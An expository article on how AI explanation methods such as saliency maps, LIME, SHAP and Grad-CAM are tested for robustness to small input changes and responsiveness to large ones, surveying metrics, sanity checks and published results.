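# Robustness and responsiveness as tests of AI explanation methods

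## What explanation methods do, and what the two requirements ask of them

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model, an input and the model's prediction for that input, and returns an account of what the prediction was based on. People want such accounts because a deep neural network computes its predictions using millions of learned numbers, and people learn little from reading those numbers directly. A doctor may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and an engineer may want to check that the diagnosis depended on tissue rather than on a label in the corner of the image. The field that builds and tests these methods is called explainable AI (XAI).

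Many explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its importance. The features are table columns for a loan application, words for a sentence, and pixels for an image. Software usually draws an image attribution over the picture as a heat map, which many papers call a saliency map. Other methods return typical examples or written sentences.

Researchers often judge these methods by two requirements, robustness and responsiveness. Robustness means that a little noise in the input should leave the explanation nearly unchanged. Responsiveness means that corruption heavy enough to change what the model does should also change the explanation. Much of the appeal of these requirements is that researchers can check both without knowing the correct explanation.

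### Three ways to make an attribution

A classifier f sorts images into classes. For an input x, it computes a score S_c(x) for every class c and predicts the class y with the highest score. E(f, x) denotes the explanation of that prediction, shortened to E(x) when the model is fixed.

The simplest attribution is a derivative, ∂S_y(x)/∂x, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score of the predicted class. *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that the resulting maps tend to look noisy. The SmoothGrad method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps. Integrated Gradients, another common variant, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image (often plain black) to the input.

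Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a blank patch across the image and records how much the score falls at each position. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution. For images, it usually works with patches of similar pixels rather than single pixels. LIME picks the altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different attributions.

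A class activation map, or CAM, starts from a late layer of an image network. Such a layer holds many channels, and each channel A_k is a coarse grid of how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each place in the image. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the general recipe as

L_c = ReLU( Σ_k w_k,c · A_k ),

a weighted sum of the channels with negative values set to zero, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The methods in this family differ mostly in where the weights w come from. The original CAM took them from the network's final linear layer, so it worked only on networks with that layout. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient of the class score over each channel and works far more widely.

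### No true explanation to compare with

Researchers can test a classifier against labelled images, but they have no labelled explanations to test an explanation method against. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a true explanation would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to supply.

Looking at a heat map is not enough to tell whether it shows what the network used. Suppose a network labels a picture "bird" and the map highlights the branch. The network may really use branches to recognise birds, or the method may be wrong. A map that highlights the bird is more reassuring than it should be, because a bad method can produce a sensible-looking map for a bad model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared the output of several standard methods with that of an edge detector, a filter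 that traces outlines without using any model. The outputs looked strikingly alike.

Researchers would like to measure faithfulness, also called fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. It is separate from plausibility, which is whether the explanation looks right to a person. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that a faithful map can expose a shortcut that people do not want the model to take.

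In a few cases, researchers can arrange to know in advance what a classifier relies on. For *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one classifier that relied only on the image and another that relied only on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations from four methods and guessed which half each classifier was using. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradient maps, which is about chance, 53% with Integrated Gradients, and 88% with a method the team had optimised for the effect of removing one half or the other. The study collected only 32 answers per method, and the most successful method had been optimised for this kind of question, but the two standard methods still gave people almost no help with a very easy task.

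For ordinary networks the usual check on faithfulness is removal. If an attribution is right, taking something away from the input should lower the score by about as much as the attribution implies. Yeh and colleagues turn this into a quantity they call infidelity. Subtract a perturbation r from x, and average the squared gap

( r · E(x) − [S_y(x) − S_y(x − r)] )²

over many choices of r. Zero would mean that the attribution predicts every change in the score.

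Removal tests also have problems. An image with a region removed is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may fall because the image is unfamiliar, even if the region was unimportant. Some of these tests also give good scores to useless maps. The Average Drop metric keeps only the highlighted region and measures how much confidence the model loses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* points out that a map marking every pixel as important can get the best possible result, because the metric then removes nothing.

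So researchers also test for properties that a faithful explanation should have, whatever its content. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced ways of scoring explanations without human judges, and sorted them into 41 groups.

### Why the requirements come as a pair

Let d be a change to the input, such as added noise. In symbols the two requirements are:

- Robustness: E(x + d) is close to E(x) when d is small.
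- Responsiveness: E(x + d) is far from E(x) when d is large enough to change what the model does.

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) demonstrated a failure of robustness. They took a photograph that a network classified as a bull mastiff and searched for the nearby image with the most different gradient map. The new image was mostly indistinguishable from the original to the eye, and the network's probability for the breed only changed from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the two gradient maps were remarkably different. Because they searched for a worst case, the example shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

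*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) illustrates responsiveness with a photograph of a flamingo. After one alteration, the network still predicted "flamingo" and the Grad-CAM map stayed much the same. After another, the network predicted "ibis" and the map emphasised different parts of the picture. The paper's general rule is that explanations should match if the prediction stays the same and differ if it changes. The paper applies the second part of this rule to changes in the model too, so heat maps should change as a network trains.

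Either requirement is easy to satisfy alone. A constant explainer, which returns the same heat map for every input, is perfectly robust but completely unresponsive. Yeh and colleagues concede that a constant and possibly nonsensical explanation is the optimum of their own robustness measure. A random explainer, which draws a new map from noise every time, satisfies responsiveness because its map changes whenever the prediction changes, but it isn't robust because the map also changes when nothing else has. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of dummy alongside nine real methods, using random pixels for the random explainer and a fixed blob in the centre of the image for the constant one.

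Some methods in real use also behave almost like a constant explainer when the model changes. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports a test on 60 brain scans in which the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones until it could no longer classify anything. Maps from Eigen-CAM still had a correlation of 1.000 with the originals, and maps from LayerCAM had a correlation of 0.920. Both methods do give different maps for different images, but this evidence suggests that the maps depend mostly on the structure of the image and very little on what the network has learned.

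The two tests can rule a method out, but passing both does not make it faithful. For example, a lookup table could store one picture per class and return the picture for whichever class the model predicts. Its output would stay the same while the prediction stayed the same and change when the prediction changed, but it would contain no information about which pixels mattered.

### Small and large in what sense

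The symbols above hide a choice, because "small" can describe the change in the input, in the prediction or in the meaning.

Distance in the input is the easiest to compute, by adding up the pixel differences and setting a limit. But a change that is small by this measure can greatly alter a network's output. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise between −0.06 and 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If the heat map changes for one of those misclassified copies, a test based on pixel distance counts the change as a failure of robustness, while a test based on the prediction counts it as a success because the explanation changed along with the network's answer.

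Judging size by the prediction avoids that contradiction but leaves open how much of the prediction must stay the same. Many studies require only that the predicted class stay the same, so a fall in confidence from 99% to 51% would count as no change. Kiourti and colleagues also require the predicted class's score to stay within a set margin. Even an identical score may not be enough to expect the same explanation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) discuss cases in which two inputs look alike and get similar outputs, but the model uses different neurons to produce them. An explanation that changed between those inputs might be correctly reflecting that difference.

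How much a change affects meaning does not track its size on either of the other scales. Flipping a photograph of a bird from left to right alters nearly every pixel, but the picture still shows a bird. Daroya and colleagues class this as a change that should not disturb the explanation, provided the heat map flips with the picture. In text, inserting "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Much of the dispute over robustness results is about which of these scales a study used, and that is not always clear from the study.

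### The vocabulary, and models versus explanations

The terminology is less settled than the ideas. Subhash and colleagues found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for one quantity, calling the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. "Consistency" is especially easy to misread. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses it for agreement between the heat maps of networks that differ only in their training random seed. *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (Sarkar, Bora and colleagues, 2025) uses it for what most others call robustness, and uses "robustness" for a score equal to consistency times responsiveness.

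| Word | What it refers to | Who uses it so |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola |
| Robustness | Consistency and responsiveness together | Sarkar and colleagues |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations, including under deliberate attack | Dembinsky and colleagues |
| Consistency | The explanation holds while the prediction holds | Daroya and colleagues; Sarkar and colleagues |
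| Consistency | Repeated runs on one input give the same explanation | Dembinsky and colleagues |
| Consistency | Retrained networks give similar explanations | *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* |
| Sensitivity | How far the explanation moves under small changes; low is good | Yeh and colleagues |
| Sensitivity | How far the explanation moves when the prediction changes; high is good | Daroya and colleagues |

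"Stability" usually means robustness, though some authors also use it for consistency across repeated runs. "Sensitivity" needs the most care because a high score is good in some papers and bad in others.

Robustness is also a property of models, and Dembinsky and colleagues chose the word "continuity" partly to avoid confusion. A model is robust when f(x + d) stays close to f(x), and its explanation is robust when E(x + d) stays close to E(x). The bull mastiff example shows that one can occur without the other, and the function f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(1000x) shows how. Moving x from 0 to about 0.003 changes f by only about 0.003, but the gradient falls from 2 to 0. A gradient explanation would therefore change from rating the feature as important to rating it as irrelevant, even though the output hardly changed and the gradient was correct at both points.

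A model's robustness affects the robustness of its explanations. If a model's output changes quickly, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too, and Subhash and colleagues report a proof by Tan and Tian that robust models yield more robust explanations than fragile ones. A poor robustness score is therefore hard to interpret, because either the explanation method or the network could be responsible. Kiourti and colleagues argue that existing tests, which use perturbations taken from attacks on classifiers, often give an explanation method a poor score because of a weakness in the network.

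## Why small changes should leave an explanation alone

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two reasons for treating cases like the bull mastiff as defects in the explanations. Others have added a practical one, that people who see similar cases explained differently can make little use of either explanation.

### The arguments for robustness

One reason is that an explanation should be valid for more than a single input. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation gives low income as the main factor. The applicant will assume that this also holds at £30,010. If the explanation at £30,010 gives a short credit history as the main factor and income almost no weight, the original explanation was true of only one input at best. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore want an explanation to stay roughly constant near the input, whether it is a heat map, a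 decision tree or a linear model.

Their other reason applies to explanations that people can use to make predictions. For example, anyone can put a new input into LIME's linear model to estimate what the complex model would output. A single linear model can stand in for the complex one across a small region only if the coefficients barely change from one input to its neighbours. Otherwise, every input needs its own linear model, and the user might as well run the complex model.

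This argument applies to fewer methods, since nobody can compute a prediction from a heat map alone. It also assumes that the simplified model was accurate to begin with.

Work on SHAP gives the validity argument some mathematical support. SHAP is a widely used attribution method that divides a prediction among the input features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites a result that SHAP values are not informative, in a technical sense, without further assumptions about the model. The paper then shows that they become informative if they stay within small enough tolerances across a region around the input. Because SHAP values add up to the prediction, they can be stable only where the model is stable. This gives some support to the objection that explanations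 of an unstable model should be unstable too.

In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) made three versions of an image of a handwritten 3, each with different small random noise. A simple network classified all three correctly with high confidence, but LIME's explanations differed substantially over which pixels had counted for and against the answer. Someone who saw all three explanations would have no reason to prefer one.

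An explanation method that isn't robust could create a legal problem for lenders. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give rejected applicants specific principal reasons for the refusal, as Chung and colleagues point out. With such a method, two people with nearly identical finances could both be refused but given different principal reasons, and neither would know what to change.

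Yeh and colleagues also expect people to lose trust in explanations that change when the input changes slightly. But trust is weak evidence of accuracy, because a developer could smooth a method until the explanations of similar inputs agreed without making any of them more accurate. Yeh and colleagues found that limited smoothing can also improve accuracy. They replaced each explanation with a weighted average of the explanations of nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does for gradients. In most of their experiments, this made the explanations more robust and lowered infidelity, the error in predicting how the model's score responds to changes in the input.

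### Four ways to put a number on it

The common measures all start with the distance between the explanations of an input x before and after adding a small change d, ‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖. The double bars usually mean Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The measures differ in what they divide this distance by and in how they combine the results for many choices of d.

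Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = max ‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖ / ‖d‖, over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Lipschitz continuity is a condition from calculus that limits how fast a function can change. The standard version applies to the whole input space, but there is no reason to expect similar explanations for very different inputs, so the robustness estimate only covers changes up to a radius ε. Because it is impossible to test every change within that radius, the 2018 study used an optimisation algorithm that chose each trial based on the previous ones. It allowed up to 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slower.

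Tiny changes make little sense for categorical columns, such as marital status. For data with such columns, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare x only with real examples from the test set within ε of it. They use the estimate only to compare methods and don't propose a passing score.

Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, drops the division:

MaxSens(x) = max ‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖, over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

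Max-sensitivity leaves out the division by distance because the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit. Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Two inputs on either side of the jump have gradients that differ by 1, however close together they are. The ratio is 1,000 if they are 0.001 apart and a million if they are 0.000001 apart, while max-sensitivity is 1 in both cases. When the Lipschitz estimate is finite, max-sensitivity is at most that estimate times ε, the largest distance allowed between the inputs.

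*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists Lipschitz stability and plain continuity as separate axioms and notes that raw gradient maps satisfy neither in practice. A measure's name also doesn't reliably show how it is calculated. *FRInGe* (2026) reports a "max sensitivity" that does divide by the size of the noise, after scaling every attribution to length 1 so that only its pattern matters.

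Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) objected in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that these measures ignore what happens inside the model. They trained a small network on a toy problem and found noisy copies of an input that kept its predicted class even though their internal representations were closer to those of the other class. They proposed three relative stability scores instead. Each score combines the percentage changes in every feature's attribution into a single length. Relative input stability divides this length by the percentage change in the input, relative representation stability by the percentage change in a hidden layer, and relative output stability by the change in the model's raw class scores. All three take the maximum over nearby inputs with the same predicted class.

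Percentages let researchers compare methods whose attributions have different scales. They also exaggerate changes in features that hardly matter. For example, a pixel whose attribution goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, use an average instead. Their Explanation Reliability Index has several components, and the one for input noise is

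ERI-S(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ), where Δ is the average of ‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖ over random Gaussian noise d.

Δ is the expected drift, an average chosen to describe ordinary operating conditions. An ERI-S score of 1 means that the explanation never moves, which a constant explainer achieves. With Euclidean distance, the score depends on the units, so dividing every attribution by 100 would bring it closer to 1 without changing what anyone learns from the explanation. However, when the team repeated its comparisons with other distances, including one that ignores scale, the ranking of methods stayed almost the same.

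| Measure | Divides the change in the explanation by | Maximum or average | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Size of the input change | Maximum | Low |
| Max-sensitivity | Nothing | Maximum | Low |
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the input | Maximum | Low |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in a hidden layer | Maximum | Low |
| Relative output stability | Change in the model's raw scores | Maximum | Low |
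| ERI-S | Nothing | Average | High, up to 1 |

Suppose that moving an input by 0.1 changes the attribution of three features from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). The second feature is now the most important. The attributions change by −0.4, 0.4 and 0, which gives a Euclidean change of √0.32, or about 0.57. If no other input change of that size or smaller scores worse, max-sensitivity is about 0.57, and the Lipschitz estimate, which divides by the input change of 0.1, is about 5.7. For the relative scores, the percentage changes are −67%, 133% and 0%, which combine to a length of about 1.49. If the model's raw scores moved by 0.02, dividing by that amount would give a relative output stability of about 75.

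ERI-S depends on how typical this change is. If every random change moved the attribution by 0.57, ERI-S would be 0.64. If nine out of ten moved it by 0.02 and the tenth by 0.57, the average drift would be 0.075 and ERI-S would be 0.93. Max-sensitivity would be 0.57 in both cases.

### Measurements from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took a handwritten digit that a small network classified correctly and added random noise to it three times. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations from several methods changed considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically. The researchers then searched near each of 100 digits for the input that made the explanation least stable. All the methods were affected, and LIME was the most fragile, which they attributed to its use of a few large patches of pixels. They concluded that perturbation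 methods are more prone to instability than gradient methods.

That ranking has not held on newer models. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on four networks that process documents such as forms and receipts. The two most robust were attention-based methods, which score each word or image patch using the weights a transformer uses to combine them. Integrated Gradients came third and occlusion fourth, while the simplest gradient methods were near the bottom on most of the study's metrics. Max-sensitivity and its average counterpart gave similar rankings. The most robust method, attention rollout, was not among the four most faithful, so a team that chose on robustness alone would have passed over at least four more faithful methods.

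Results for tables of data are less settled. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested three methods on 32 datasets: LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and Feature Ablation, which replaces one column at a time with its average value. LIME was generally the steadiest. Among models with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 90% and 95%, and on inputs that every model classified correctly, the mean average sensitivity was 0.181 for LIME, 0.641 for Feature Ablation and 1.362 for Kernel SHAP. LIME also had the lowest faithfulness in that group, at 0.129 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.283 for Kernel SHAP and 0.824 for Feature Ablation. (Feature Ablation had an advantage there, because the faithfulness test also works by replacing features.)

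In one group of results, Feature Ablation's max-sensitivity reached 72.6, although its average sensitivity never exceeded 0.862. Pereira and colleagues conclude that acceptable averages can hide rare, very large changes. This is plausible, but the two figures cannot come from the same noisy copies, because the study used 20 copies per input and a maximum of 72.6 would make the average at least 3.6. Some of LIME's reported averages even exceed the corresponding maxima.

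Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, found SHAP more stable than LIME, but they measured stability across repeated runs on the same input rather than under small changes to it. They ran each method 50 times and checked how far down the ranking of features the scores stayed clearly separate across runs. On random forest models, SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% of inputs from a heart disease dataset and for 96% or more from three other datasets.

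This run-to-run variation can distort a robustness score. If LIME or SHAP gives different answers for one input because it draws random samples, it will also give different answers for two similar inputs, and that difference will look like sensitivity to noise. Pereira and colleagues allowed 200 samples per explanation, and one of their datasets had 1,776 features, so sampling may account for part of Kernel SHAP's poor result. One remedy is to measure how much SHAP and LIME vary with the random seed alone, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) does, and use that as a baseline for judging any other change.

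For gradient methods the cause of instability is better understood. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work it out for a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where w holds the weights and H is a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w · x) times w. Moving x by d changes the gradient only as far as the slope H′ changes, and this gives the bound

‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖d‖.

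H″ is the curvature of H, so gradient maps are robust when the model's output curves gently and can be fragile when the output has many shallow ripples, as in x + 0.001 · sin(1000x).

Since curvature is a property of the model, Bhusal and colleagues tried to improve the maps through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. The resulting gradient maps changed less under random noise, but relative output stability got worse on all three of their image datasets. On small pictures of clothing, for example, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12. Smoothing an early layer of the network during training brought that figure back down to 11.77. Relative output stability probably got worse because adversarial training makes the network's scores move less, so the measure divides by a smaller number. Whether adversarial training appeared to make the explanations better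 or worse therefore depended on the choice of denominator.

The choice between maximum and average matters at least as much. Sengupta and colleagues report an ERI-S of 0.9921 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, or an average drift of about 0.008. This figure is hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the attributions. Their results for sensor and electricity data are even harder to use, because the table of drifts contains a negative number, and an average of distances cannot be negative. A good CIFAR-10 score would still be compatible with examples like the bull mastiff, because random noise and deliberately chosen noise test different things.

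### Random noise and chosen noise

Random noise represents accidents such as sensor error, dust on a scanner or a rounding difference in a form. Adversarial noise is chosen by searching for the change that distorts the explanation most while leaving the prediction the same. Chung and colleagues list the two as separate ways for explanations to fail, and note that an attacker can completely alter an explanation through changes that people cannot see. Attackers may instead tamper with the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites work in which an adversary altered a biased model so that its LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless.

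Random noise and noise chosen by an attacker have very different effects on images because images have so many pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If only one direction of change disturbs the explanation, typically about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of the length of random noise lies in that direction, whereas an attacker can put all of it there.

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes two scores. The worst-case score is the largest change in the explanation that a search can find within a given radius of the input while the predicted class stays the same. The probabilistic score is the share of all inputs within that radius for which the explanation changes badly, defined as a correlation below 0.4 between the old and new heat maps.

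A genetic algorithm searches for the worst case. It starts with 1,000 noisy copies of the image and rates each one by how far its heat map has moved, with a penalty for any copy that changes the predicted class. Copies with high ratings are more likely to become parents of the next generation, which mixes their pixels and adds a few random alterations. The algorithm runs for 500 rounds and needs no access to the inside of the network, so it also works for LIME and SHAP.

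Random sampling finds much lower maxima than the genetic algorithm. With 500,000 samples each, random sampling found a max-sensitivity of 38.5 on CIFAR-10, while the genetic algorithm found 328.1. The Lipschitz estimates were 40.2 and 314.9. Many published maxima come from far fewer draws, including those in the tabular benchmark, which uses 20 per input. *FRInGe* uses ten and correctly describes its score as an approximation, not a worst-case bound.

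The probabilistic score has the opposite difficulty, because bad changes can be so rare that ordinary sampling never finds one. Huang and colleagues break the rare event into a series of more common ones. They find a mild level of distortion that about a tenth of the samples reach, then generate new samples that all reach it and find a stronger level that about a tenth of those reach. They repeat this up to the level that counts as bad. Five such steps would give an estimated probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

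Two networks can look equally bad in the worst case even when a bad change is far more likely for one than for the other. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the worst heat maps the search found had an average correlation of 0.02 with the originals. The natural logarithm of the probability of a bad change averaged −18.63, which corresponds to about one in 120 million. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the worst-case correlation was similar, at 0.06, but the probability of a bad change was about 2%, partly because the study allowed ten times as much noise per pixel.

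An average of logarithms describes a typical image, but the result for any single image may be much worse. In a separate test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average logarithm was −0.79, equivalent to a probability of 45%.

An attempted fix can also affect the two scores very differently. Huang and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on curvature, the same property that limits robustness in the one-layer bound. The average logarithm fell from −18.63 to −99.20, so random noise would practically never produce a bad change. But the worst-case correlation only rose from 0.02 to 0.08, so an attacker could still find an image that kept the prediction and distorted the explanation almost as much as before.

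## Why large changes should alter an explanation

Responsiveness tests can rule out an explainer that always gives the same explanation, which robustness measures cannot do. If someone destroys the evidence behind a prediction and the explanation stays the same, the explanation cannot have depended on that evidence. Likewise, if an explanation stays the same after a network loses everything it has learned, the explanation cannot have described what the network learned.

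*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives a medical example. A team trains one network on CT scans with their correct diagnoses and another on the same scans with diagnoses assigned at random. If both networks yield the same explanations, those explanations cannot show anything about the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

### Three kinds of large change

Researchers may corrupt the input until the prediction changes. Sarkar and colleagues expect a class activation map to rank the regions of an image differently once noise has changed the network's prediction. The model stays fixed, so this tests whether the explanation reflects changes in the model's behavior from one input to another.

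Researchers may also keep the image and the model the same but ask for an explanation of a different class. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the saliency map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". Some methods do badly on this test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that certain gradient-based methods do little to distinguish one neuron from another.

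Researchers may also replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. A linear model shows why this should change the explanation. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂). Changing the weights from (3, 1) to (−2, 5) changes which feature matters more and reverses the direction of the first feature's effect, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one of the two models.

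### The weight randomisation test of 2018

In a workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained networks. The team expanded the work later that year in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which introduced the model parameter randomisation test, or MPRT:

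1. Compute the explanation of a trained network's prediction for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. Then explain the same class for the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new explanation is to the original.

In another version, the team randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers a method depends on.

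The main experiment randomised Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, in 17 stages. The team also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps by eye and with several similarity measures, including Spearman rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Spearman correlation measures how similarly two maps rank pixels by importance. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and gives identical images a score of 1.

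Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as the team randomised the network's weights, so those methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU. This makes the maps look cleaner, but earlier theoretical work had found that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

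The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. In its explanation of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation also stayed high if the team ignored the signs of the attributions, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The attributions did depend on the weights, but someone looking at the picture could easily have missed this.

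In a related test, the team shuffled the training labels of the digit and clothing pictures and trained networks to memorise them. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of each digit as evidence for the answer, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

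The team explained why some heat maps resemble the output of an edge detector by analysing a network with a single layer. The network slides one small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant across a plain area of the image and changes at an edge, so the gradient does the same. The outline of an object can therefore appear in the heat map of an untrained network.

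### Objections to the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent Integrated Gradients, argued in reply that two choices in the workshop paper's analysis had caused the method's bad result.

Black pixels can inflate the rank correlation between two attribution maps. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so if the baseline is black, every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero whatever the network's weights are. Nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image is black, so two maps of the same digit agree perfectly on most of their pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly set the same half of the positions to zero in two random lists of positive numbers, the rank correlation between the lists was above 0.8.

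The other choice was to drop the signs, which treats evidence for a digit and evidence against it as the same. As the network was randomised, the correlation fell to 0 with signs included, but to about 0.4 without signs when only non-black pixels were counted. Multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave two results with almost the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the image.

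This defence works well for the numbers that Integrated Gradients produces, but less well for the pictures that people look at. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualisation needs more work, and they do not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. By publication, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reported correlations both with and without signs.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random network both react to it. A correct explanation method could therefore give nearly the same map for both. Many ImageNet photographs show one centred object, so the same problem may affect them.

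To separate the two networks, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct answer depended on only part of the picture. In one, they divided the classes into two groups, put a small photograph from each group side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from the first group. The maps for a random network highlighted both photographs, while the maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso. This was true of both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, now passed. The evidence is mainly example maps, but they are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation's results can depend on the model.

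Work on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, also suggests that the result of a randomisation check depends on more than the explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that explanations of the detector EfficientDet-D0 pass these checks, including those from a smoothed form of Guided Backpropagation.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons, did badly under weight randomisation. But when the team blurred the most highly rated patches in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and the LRP variants were better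 than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients at finding the patches that mattered to the prediction. Several of the team had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but their two explanations for the contradiction can be checked independently.

One explanation is that the similarity measures favour noisy maps. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

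where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A random explainer achieves this without any information about the network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so a gradient method can get a good score because its maps are noisy, because they depend on the weights, or both. The test cannot tell these apart.

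The other explanation is that randomising a network from the top leaves much of it working. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If two groups of neurons are equally large and every signal in one is at least ten times as strong as any signal in the other, a theorem in the paper shows that random weights would let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3% of the time.

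Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should therefore hardly change, so a method could only do better on a test that rewards change by being less accurate.

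Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights enough to change the model's behaviour should change the explanation. They would use the randomisation test only to detect whether randomising the weights changes the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise calls passing the test the bare minimum for an explanation method.

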